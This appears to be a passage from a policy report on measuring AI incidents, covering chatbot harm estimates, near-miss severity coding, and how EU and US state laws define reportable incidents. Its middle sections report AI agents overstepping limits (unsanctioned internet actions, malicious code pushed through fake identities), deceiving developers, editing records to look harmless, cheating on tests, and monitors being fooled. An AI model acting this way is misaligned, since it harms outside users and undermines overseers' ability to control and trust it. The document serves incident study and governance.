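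Mengesha and colleagues use the database figures only as a lower bound and call them "directionally consistent" with their main estimate. This is weak support because their own procedure rules out inferring a trend if either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two.

### From 0.15 percent to 4 million conversations

The main estimate starts from figures OpenAI published in October 2025. About 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide. OpenAI also published test results on how often its models gave undesired answers in such conversations.

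| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant US conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Failing conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failing conversations per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose while the rate fell, so the classification is "mitigating". The figures depend on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong |
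|---|---|
| 0.15 percent of weekly users had a relevant conversation throughout both years | OpenAI published one figure, late in the second year |
| Each of these users had one relevant conversation a week | Some have several, and a long conversation can count again each week |
| About 18 percent of users are in the US, and web traffic shows ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | Both are rough, and ChatGPT's share fell to around 60 percent |
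| User numbers changed in a straight line between known months | Growth may have come in bursts |
| 60 percent of answers failed until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent afterwards | OpenAI tested "challenging" conversations, gave some results only as graphs or relative changes, and published nothing for models before GPT-4o |
| People used the default model | Some chose another |
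| Other chatbots had the same users and failed equally often | Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, and companion apps tend to agree with users |

The 0.15 percent figure matters less to the trend than it seems. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure share, so an error that affects both years equally changes the totals but not the rate. The 0.60 figure for 2024 is the assumed failure share, which may well be too high for ordinary conversations because the tests used challenging ones.

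The assumption about other chatbots is more serious, but the direction of the trend stays the same even under a much less favorable assumption. If other chatbots had 40 percent of use from August 2025 and did not improve at all, the 2025 rate would be about 0.44 instead of 0.33, with about 5.4 million failing conversations.

The annual totals also obscure a rise and fall in the monthly estimates. The same inputs give about 133,000 failing conversations in January 2024, roughly 640,000 in July 2025 and 126,000 in December 2025. If OpenAI's test results carry over to real use, the monthly number was back to its starting level by the end of 2025, although seven times as many people used chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period, but quarterly periods would have shown this one.

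To express their uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Thousands of random draws from those ranges gave these weights:

- mitigating: 58.6 percent
- unclassifiable: 31.6 percent
- escalating: 9.8 percent

A final step moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction, so these weights are not simple probabilities. Without that step, the same inputs give roughly 82 percent for mitigating, 14 for escalating and 4 for unclassifiable. The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although one was calculated from the other. Mengesha and colleagues assign "medium" confidence, which seems fair for the direction of the trend but too high for the figure of 4 million.

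### When to stop counting incidents

Mengesha and colleagues name two situations in which incident reports are the wrong tool. One is a harm common enough for a population survey to detect, such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The other is a harm too diffuse, private or personal for people to report. A coder could apply this as follows:

1. If a source identifies a bounded episode, an AI system and an affected person or group, record an incident, however common the harm is.
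2. If it doesn't, record an issue or a composite narrative and link it to any survey or provider data. Keep the statistic out of the harm count.
3. Stop using incident counts to measure a harm's frequency or trend when an independent estimate in the same unit is more than 100 times the number of recorded cases, or when composite narratives supply most of the count.

The factor of 100 is a judgment, but when the database covers less than 1 percent of cases, a little extra press attention can double the count with no change in the harm. The third step removes the harm from the statistics but keeps individual cases in the database, because a documented suicide, for example, can show how a safeguard failed in a way a survey can't.

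Surveys work well for harms that people can describe, such as distress, lost trust or dependence. They work badly for polluted information because people who believe an error don't know to report it. Provider data can show what a system wrote and how often, but outsiders need to check the tests and definitions. Providers also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

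Media data cannot replace either. In a presentation on its monitor, the OECD reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share. Such shares partly correct for the growth of AI news, but they still measure what journalists cover.

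For some harms, there is no usable data. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake investment scams, partly because failed attempts go unrecorded and few fraud victims report the crime to the authorities. The right entry for the frequency of such a harm is "not measured", since a zero would suggest that the harm did not occur.

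## Misbehavior without realized harm

A zero is also ambiguous in the record of a single event, because events can end without harm for very different reasons. Suppose the pharmacy's stock-ordering agent can also reach the patients' allergy records:

| What the agent does | Why nobody is harmed | Realized harm | What the pharmacy should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tries to delete the records, and the database refuses because the agent has no permission to delete | Stopped by a safeguard | 0 | Keep the safeguard |
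| It deletes the records, but a technician happened to copy them that morning for another purpose | Stopped by luck | 0 | Add a safeguard, urgently |
| It deletes the records of invented patients in a practice copy | Confined to a test | 0 | Find out whether it would do the same with the real records |
| It sorts the records alphabetically after being told to leave them alone | Harmless by nature | 0 | Very little |

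A scheme that records only realized harm gives all four events the same value. If a database holds 100 such events a year and the number stopped by luck rises from 5 to 30, the harm field is still zero for all 100.

To distinguish a safeguard from luck, the coder can ask whether someone put the barrier in place to catch this kind of act, and whether it would probably catch the same act again. "Confined to a test" should mean that the effects could not leave the test environment, so the attack on Hugging Face does not belong in that row, even though it began in an evaluation.

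### A procedure for potential severity

Potential severity is how bad the credible outcome would have been had nothing stopped the event. A coder can rate it in four steps:

1. State the credible next step in one sentence.
2. Name the barrier that prevented it, and who was responsible for that barrier.
3. Judge how dependable the barrier was, from its design and its record.
4. Rate the likely outcome, with a lowest and a highest plausible value.

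For example, the pharmacy's messaging agent prepares a text telling 8,000 patients to double their dose of blood thinner. An employee looking for a different message notices and cancels it. We assume that one in ten patients who follow the advice would be seriously injured, and use a five-level scale based on the number of people injured: none (1), 1 to 9 (2), 10 to 99 (3), 100 to 999 (4), and 1,000 or more (5).

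| What the coder imagines | Patients who follow the advice | Injured | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee cancels the text, as she did | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The text goes out, puzzled patients call, and the pharmacy corrects it within two hours | 1% of 8,000 | 8 | 2 |
| The text goes out, and nobody corrects it until a hospital calls | 5% of 8,000 | 40 | 3 |
| A hundred pharmacy chains of the same size all send the text, uncorrected | 5% of 800,000 | 4,000 | 5 |

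The same canceled text can therefore be rated 1, 2, 3 or 5, depending on what the coder imagines would have happened otherwise. Coders can narrow the choice by following a fixed rule, which is to remove the barrier that stopped the event and change nothing else. This rule excludes the top row, which removes no barrier, and the bottom row, which adds 99 failures for which there is no evidence. Patients would still have called the pharmacy, so the best rating is 2, with a range of 2 to 3 in case they called late.

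The record should have a separate field for the barrier's reliability. If the employee would notice such a text only one time in four, it would be sent 75 percent of the time, causing an average of six injuries per attempt (0.75 × 8). An automatic dose check that misses one text in 1,000 would reduce that average to 0.008. Storing only the product of likelihood and severity would make different problems look the same. With the automatic check in place, a text that could injure 6,000 people would also cause an average of six injuries (0.001 × 6,000). The first pharmacy needs a better barrier. The second already has a good one, so it should ask why an agent can text so many people at once.

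### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

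| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

By these figures, the rate for Mythos 5 would be about 21 percent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

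In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, so a realized-harm field would be zero.

The credible next step is that the maintainer accepts the code and users install it. In a similar event, according to IST, Mythos 5 published a malicious package during one of Anthropic's evaluations, and the package ran on fifteen systems belonging to outsiders in the roughly one hour it was available. If the five levels counted affected systems instead of injured people, fifteen would be a 3. A popular project could have reached thousands of systems, which would be a 5, while a quick discovery could have kept the number below ten. Because the project's number of users is unknown, the entry should be a 3 with a range of 2 to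 5. Even that may be too high, because malicious code can run on a system without doing serious damage.

As with clean test runs, a single refusal by the maintainer is weak evidence that the barrier was dependable. After one refusal, the failure rate could still be as high as 95 percent, and it would take about 60 refusals in a row to lower that limit to 5 percent. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. AISI also detected the agent's behavior partly by luck. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

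AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real internet. That uncertainty affects any claim that the agent was deceptive, but not the potential severity, because the code would have done the same thing to users' machines either way. The test conditions matter more, because they mean a rating of these runs can't be carried over to the models as the public uses them. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope, although agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

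### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

Potential severity measures what an act could have caused. METR grades how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the act. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and it held 44 incidents as of June 2026:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) | 21 |
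| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from published documents happened in real use, and it leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior.

Each incident has one score for overreach and one for deception, as defined in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by getting around a safeguard or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent can score high on only one of these, as when it openly ignores a restriction, or stays within its limits but lies about its results. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent did some of both.

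Both axes have four tiers, which range from acts that stay within the task's bounds, through subversion of routine security or monitoring, to resistance to an active human investigation or shutdown attempt. An incident gets a tier whether or not anyone was hurt, so incidents without realized harm do not all score zero. However, the tiers do not measure the stakes. An agent that skillfully hides its cheating on a programming test could get a higher deception tier than one that openly deletes a hospital's records.

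Within each tier, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, gives a finer score. It rates overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Using human difficulty to rate agents is questionable, because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for agents, so the overreach score may partly measure skill. The grader may also be biased, since seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card. Any such bias can affect only an incident's position within its tier, and METR could test for it by having another developer's model score the same seven.

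The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often misbehavior occurs. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, but it included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

METR found five incidents in which the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied". That condition affects how dependable the barrier is. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But according to METR, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the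 researcher's notes and brainstorming. A coder should therefore record what the monitoring covered during the incident, not just that the company had monitoring.

### Loss-of-control levels

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a warning scale for loss of control, a state in which people can no longer prevent or reverse an AI system's actions outside its authorized limits. The scale has five levels above a baseline of zero and uses seven indicators: scheming, deception, manipulation, unauthorized resource acquisition, self-preserving behavior, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behavior.

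| Level | Main criteria, condensed |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1: Low | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3: High | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
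| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behavior that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5: Emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale |

In August, IST placed the AISI runs at Level 2, along with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the behavior had reached real systems and all the cases shared one indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition. But IST also found deception and manipulation in the malicious code case, which brings that case to three indicators, a criterion listed under Level 4. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, which could count as strategic concealment.

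A coder could justify almost any of the middle levels. Level 1 fits if an evaluation with internet access still counts as controlled. Level 3 fits because two or more indicators occurred together, and Level 4 fits if meeting one of its criteria is enough. The scale joins some criteria with "and/or" and others only with semicolons, so coders cannot tell how many must apply.

The best argument against Level 4 comes from IST's *Q&A* (2026), in which one of the scale's creators says that moving from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so by that test the case stays below Level 4. IST could resolve the conflict by requiring irreversibility for Level 4 and treating the other criteria as supporting evidence.

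A more basic limitation for incident databases is that the scale rates the general situation rather than individual incidents. "Multiple production incidents" can't describe one event, and an incident's level could rise because of something that happened elsewhere a month later. A database can store the level as IST's dated assessment but shouldn't use it as the incident's severity.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades loss of control by severity and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Its lowest degree, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience. The time the maintainer spent on the malicious code might qualify as inconvenience. An attempt that a permission setting blocks before anyone notices would probably fall outside the scale.

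### Criteria for international escalation

Some incidents need a response before anyone can rate them carefully. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight questions for deciding whether governments should coordinate across borders. The answers lead to one of three results: escalate, alert or discard.

| Question | Likely answer for the AISI runs |
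|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Yes |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes; the framework excludes no domains |
| 3. Is there an immediate trigger? | No |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Yes: GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier |
| 5. Is there harm in a recognized category, and is it severe? | None known from the AISI runs; some from the Hugging Face attack |
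| 6. Does containing its spread need international coordination? | Probably not, since AISI and GitHub dealt with it directly |
| 7. Does it have irreversible consequences across borders? | None known |
| 8. Does a near miss or hazard reveal poorly controlled harm? | Yes |

The result would most likely be an alert. But under the pattern question, incidents involving the same model within about 30 days count as a cluster, and the assessor rates their combined harm. The cluster would be escalated if that harm reached "severe" on MIT's scale. The scale's levels have no published definitions.

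The immediate triggers are where this scheme differs most from one based on realized harm. They are expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, the uncontained theft of a highly capable model's weights, and a developer's lack of confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. Any one of these leads to escalation even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues argue that a developer who discovers that its weights were stolen can't see what the thieves do with them, so it could never confirm the harm that a stricter rule would require.

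Applying the framework to ten documented cases led to escalation in five, alerts in two and no action in three. The case of the AI agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer led to an alert, and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code led to escalation.

To assess reversibility, Gomez and colleagues' framework also rates the share of the earlier state that cannot be recovered, from 0 to 1, at four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the wider society. If nobody can regain control, the technical and social layers each get a 1. The assessor starts with the worst value that the first reports allow and revises it later.

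Responders can sensibly start from the worst case, since they may lose options if they dismiss an event too soon. The rating should be revised later, because a database of unrevised worst cases would exaggerate the danger. On the morning of July 28, AISI knew little more than that data was leaving its systems through Tor, so a high provisional rating would have been reasonable. An hour later, every run had been stopped and the value for the first layer was close to 0. The record should include both ratings and the time of each.

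### Speculation and alarm

Critics can object that potential severity is speculation presented as data. The canceled text could be rated 2 or 5, and nobody can prove either rating wrong, because the event never happened. The people who publish ratings may also benefit from high ones, because evaluators show that their work matters, think tanks get attention for their frameworks, and newspapers get a headline. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence could cause unnecessary alarm and reduce confidence in the process. IST complains that commentary on the summer's incidents either was very alarmist or greatly played them down, which suggests that people disagree widely even about well-documented cases.

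Ratings could also penalize developers for disclosing incidents. Nearly half of METR's catalogue (21 of 44) comes from Anthropic's system cards, at least partly because Anthropic published those incidents. If the press ranked developers by the potential severity of their near misses, the easiest way for a company to improve its position would be to disclose less.

People can learn from near misses before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields formally track near misses to detect problems, and that no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI. One advantage of tracking them is that there are more cases to study. Suppose agents attempt a harmful act 50 times a year and a safeguard fails to stop one attempt in 100. A database of realized harm would gain one case every two years on average, while a record of near misses would gain about 50 a year, each with information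 about what the agent tried and what stopped it.

The objection is a persuasive argument against rating potential severity, but a much weaker one against keeping the rest of the record. AISI decided to tighten internet access, build live monitoring and check that its tasks are solvable. It based those decisions on what the agents did and which barriers were missing, and would have made them whether the potential severity was 2 or 5. A project with little time should therefore record the act and the barrier first, and rate potential severity only when it has to decide which cases to investigate. It should never add potential severity to totals for realized harm.

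### What makes a rating checkable

Someone who doubts a rating should be able to find the assumption they disagree with, change it and see how that affects the rating. The entries below are for the rejected code in the AISI runs.

| What the record must contain | Entry |
|---|---|
| The attempted act, with an evidence grade | Malicious code proposed to a public project; B, from AISI's published account |
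| Realized harm, in a separate field | None known |
| Why no harm followed | Stopped by a safeguard: human review |
| Credible next step | The maintainer accepts the code, and users install it |
| Who was responsible for the barrier | The project's maintainer, not AISI or the developer |
| Evidence of dependability | One known refusal; AISI calls the margin narrow in several cases |
| Barriers that would have remained | Users who inspect or isolate new code |
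| Conditions unlike ordinary use | Cyber filters off; open internet access; some tasks set up wrongly |
| Number exposed | Unknown; the project's number of users would settle it |
| Comparable event | Fifteen outside systems in about an hour, in Anthropic's evaluation |
| Rating and range | 3, from 2 to 5, on the scale of affected systems |
| Rater, date and version of the scale | Needed for every rating, including revised ones |

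The number of users exposed affects the range most. If the project turned out to have only 50 users, the top of the range would fall from 5 to 3. The entry on who was responsible for the barrier shows that the last protection belonged to an outsider who had never agreed to take part in the test.

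## Legal incident definitions and database fields

The rejected code in the AISI runs may rate a 3 for potential severity, but no law requires incident reporting because of such a rating. Reporting duties depend on statutory definitions, which combine several conditions. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU, California and New York laws do not define "incident" on its own.

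### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
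- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Outcome (b) requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible. If an AI system cuts off a city's power for a day and engineers then restore it fully, the disruption is serious but probably not irreversible. The event could still qualify under (a) if a hospital patient died as a result.

Some of the conditions are hard to test. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that before (c) can trigger a report, somebody has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in a developer's data. Developers also have no measurable threshold for "serious" harm to health. By contrast, DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, uses figures that a database could store as numbers, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more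 than 24 hours.

An event can meet the definition without anyone having to report it. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, usually the application builder or the model developer.

In the pharmacy case, the customer's hospital stay could well count as serious harm to health, and the assistant's advice led to it at least indirectly. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 treats harm as indirect when a person acts on a system's wrong output. But a pharmacy's website assistant is not obviously a high-risk system. If it isn't one, the software firm has no duty under Article 73, even if the event fits the definition.

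The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reports under Article 55. It has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Article 3(49) doesn't list such breaches as an outcome, so a developer that follows the Code may report events that a coder using only the Act would leave out.

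### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Developers or users lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
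4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

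The second kind therefore probably requires harm above one of those thresholds, since a risk of 50 deaths has not really materialized if two people are hurt. The first and third kinds require only one injury. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", so coders and developers have to decide when a model that exceeds its instructions is out of control.

Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. A California State Legislature analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", so this restriction was at least partly deliberate. Stealing a frontier model's weights without injuring anyone is not a critical safety incident, although the same theft could fall under the EU's code.

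Gomez and colleagues' paper quotes a clause on stolen weights that covers property damage as well as death and bodily injury, and cites it to section 1107, which is among the law's whistleblower protections. The definition that triggers reports to the state, in section 22757.11, mentions only death and bodily injury, so a coder should record the section number along with the condition.

The thresholds also exclude many serious events. In the paper's example, a data breach affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below both figures. The paper also reports that Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour at its peak. California's law has no rule for adding up small harms, and images that cause no bodily injury or large property loss would not meet its definition, however many there were. Outcome (c) of the EU's definition might cover them.

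New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, adopts the same four kinds of incident. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the amended text, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

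Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The Illinois law uses the same four kinds of incident and adds yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

The table gives the position as of October 2026. The deadlines are maximums.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force |
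|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, in practice |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2, 2025 |
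| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours | 2027 or 2028 (sources differ) |

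The first row has two dates because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later date applies to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement does not affect Article 55.

All three states also require developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

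The states count their reporting deadlines from different events. In California, the 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company in New York therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. A coder would need the date on which the developer had enough facts, which is rarely public.

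The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is unclear. Morrison Foerster writes that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives no separate date for incident reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for incident reporting. A database should store both dates with their sources until someone checks them against the statute.

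New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it can penalize only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### A crosswalk from legal conditions to fields

A match is full only if the field alone could settle the condition. "US" refers to the definition that the three states share.

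| Legal condition | Nearest field in a public database | Match | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths (EU, US) | CSET: deaths | Full | |
| Country of the incident (EU) | OECD monitor: country | Full | |
| Serious injury or harm to health (EU, US) | CSET: injuries; MIT: physical and psychological ratings | Partial | A threshold for "serious" |
| Direct or indirect causal link (EU) | OECD framework: how the system relates to the incident | Partial | The steps between the output and the harm |
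| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (EU) | OECD framework: critical infrastructure | Partial | Whether anyone could undo the disruption |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations (EU) | OECD framework: effects on rights | Partial | The obligation, and whether someone breached it |
| Serious harm to property or the environment (EU) | MIT: ratings for both | Partial | A threshold for "serious" |
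| High-risk system (EU) | OECD framework: industry and task | Partial | The legal classification |
| More than $1 billion in property damage (US) | OECD framework: amount of harm | Partial | A separate figure for property |
| No meaningful human oversight (US) | CSET: autonomy level | Partial | Whether the oversight was meaningful |
| Cyberattack or weapons assistance (US) | MIT: risk domain | Partial | The level of assistance; whether the model acted alone |
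| More than 10²⁶ training operations (US) | Model name, at most | None | Training compute |
| Unauthorized access to model weights (US, EU code) | | None | Who gained access, and what they did with the weights |
| Deception of the developer to subvert controls (US) | | None | Whom the model deceived, and which control it got around |
| Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior (US) | | None | The purpose of the test |
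| Materially increased catastrophic risk (US) | | None | A comparison with the risk before the event |
| Date the developer knew enough (US, EU) | | None | The developer's internal timeline |

Even the full match for deaths is limited in practice, because CSET stopped coding new incidents in 2024. The OECD framework's severity field may also mislead coders, because one of its values, "serious incident", resembles the EU's term. A submitter who picks that value has not necessarily checked the Act's conditions.

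METR's catalogue of agent incidents comes closest to the fourth kind of critical safety incident, but it also includes deception of users, while the state laws count only deception of the developer.

Most of the missing conditions could become factual fields. A database could record whether anyone accessed the weights, who was deceived (user, developer, evaluator or outsider), what behavior a test was meant to elicit, and whether the developer was using the model internally. California, New York and Illinois already ask about internal use in every incident report, along with the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

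Whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment, because the statute gives no unit, baseline or minimum increase. If a model hides one forbidden command from its developer's monitor, one expert might think this considerably raises the chance of a catastrophe, while another might think it only reveals a weakness the developer already knew about. A database can at best record who made the assessment, when, and for what reasons.

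### The Hugging Face incident under both definitions

The table applies both definitions to the published facts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It is an interpretation of the legal texts, not a legal finding.

| Definition | Relevant facts | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU (a): death or serious harm to health | None reported | Not met |
| EU (b): irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines | Probably not met |
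| EU (c): fundamental rights | Agents used other people's logins; the published accounts don't settle whether they copied personal data | Undetermined |
| EU (d): serious harm to property | Repair costs and copied code; no published total | Undetermined |
| California 1: weights | No reported injury, and no reported theft of a frontier model's weights | Not met |
| California 2: catastrophic harm | A cyberattack, arguably without meaningful oversight, but no known harm near either threshold | Not met |
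| California 3: loss of control | Arguably a loss of control, but nobody was injured | Not met |
| California 4: deception of the developer | Some agents altered the record of their commands | Undetermined |

It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act applied. The Act generally exempts testing of models that are not yet on the market, which could cover the unreleased prototype. But the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, whose category "serious cybersecurity breach" describes the event much better than any of the Act's four outcomes. If the five-day reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, a report would have been due by July 25.

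California's fourth kind of incident is the hardest to judge. The test measured hacking ability, so the deception probably took place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The falsified commands that METR found are good evidence of deceptive techniques. It is less clear that the agents used these techniques against OpenAI's controls, because the known cases were small and the agents were probably targeting mainly the scorer.

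It is unclear whether the incident meets the last condition, increased catastrophic risk. The agents' cooperation in the attack suggests a danger that OpenAI had not contained. But the cyber filters were off, so the same models might pose much less risk in ordinary use.

If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, California's deadline was August 4. The deadline may have been later, because the deception is what would make the incident reportable, and OpenAI may have learned of the falsified commands after it learned of the attack. New York's law was not yet in force. Neither the EU's AI Office nor California's Office of Emergency Services appears to have said publicly whether the incident qualifies.

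### Deriving the legal category

It is better to code the facts of an incident and let software apply each law's rule to them than to code "critical safety incident" as yes or no. A yes-or-no field would be quick to fill in, but it wouldn't show which condition decided the answer, and the table above shows how much can depend on one condition.

The rule has to handle missing information. If yes is 1, unknown is ½ and no is 0, then conditions that must all hold take the lowest value among them, and alternatives take the highest. For California's fourth kind, the Hugging Face values are ½ for deception of the developer, 1 for being outside a test designed to elicit it, and ½ for increased risk:

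kind 4 = min(½, 1, ½) = ½

whole definition = max(0, 0, 0, ½) = ½

The result is "undetermined", which is more accurate than "yes" or "no". The ½ stands for "unknown" and does not mean a 50 percent chance.

Laws change more often than the facts of an old incident, so a record that includes those facts is easier to update. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack by a frontier model seriously injures 70 people. That number is below the 100-person threshold in the earlier version of New York's law but above the 50-person threshold in the final version. Software can update the category in seconds if the record contains the number 70, but somebody has to read the sources again if it contains only a "no" for whether the incident met the threshold. More changes are likely, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions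 of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

The main argument for coding the legal category directly is that words like "meaningful" and "materially" require judgment about the whole case, which a formula may handle badly. A database can store a lawyer's judgment as a dated assessment, with the lawyer's name and the version of the law used. A decision by a regulator or court should go in the field for formal findings. A coder's own label should look different from both, because if no report is publicly known, "critical safety incident: yes" could imply that a company broke the law.

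### Confidential reports

Very little of what developers report under these laws will reach public databases. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the EU, reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

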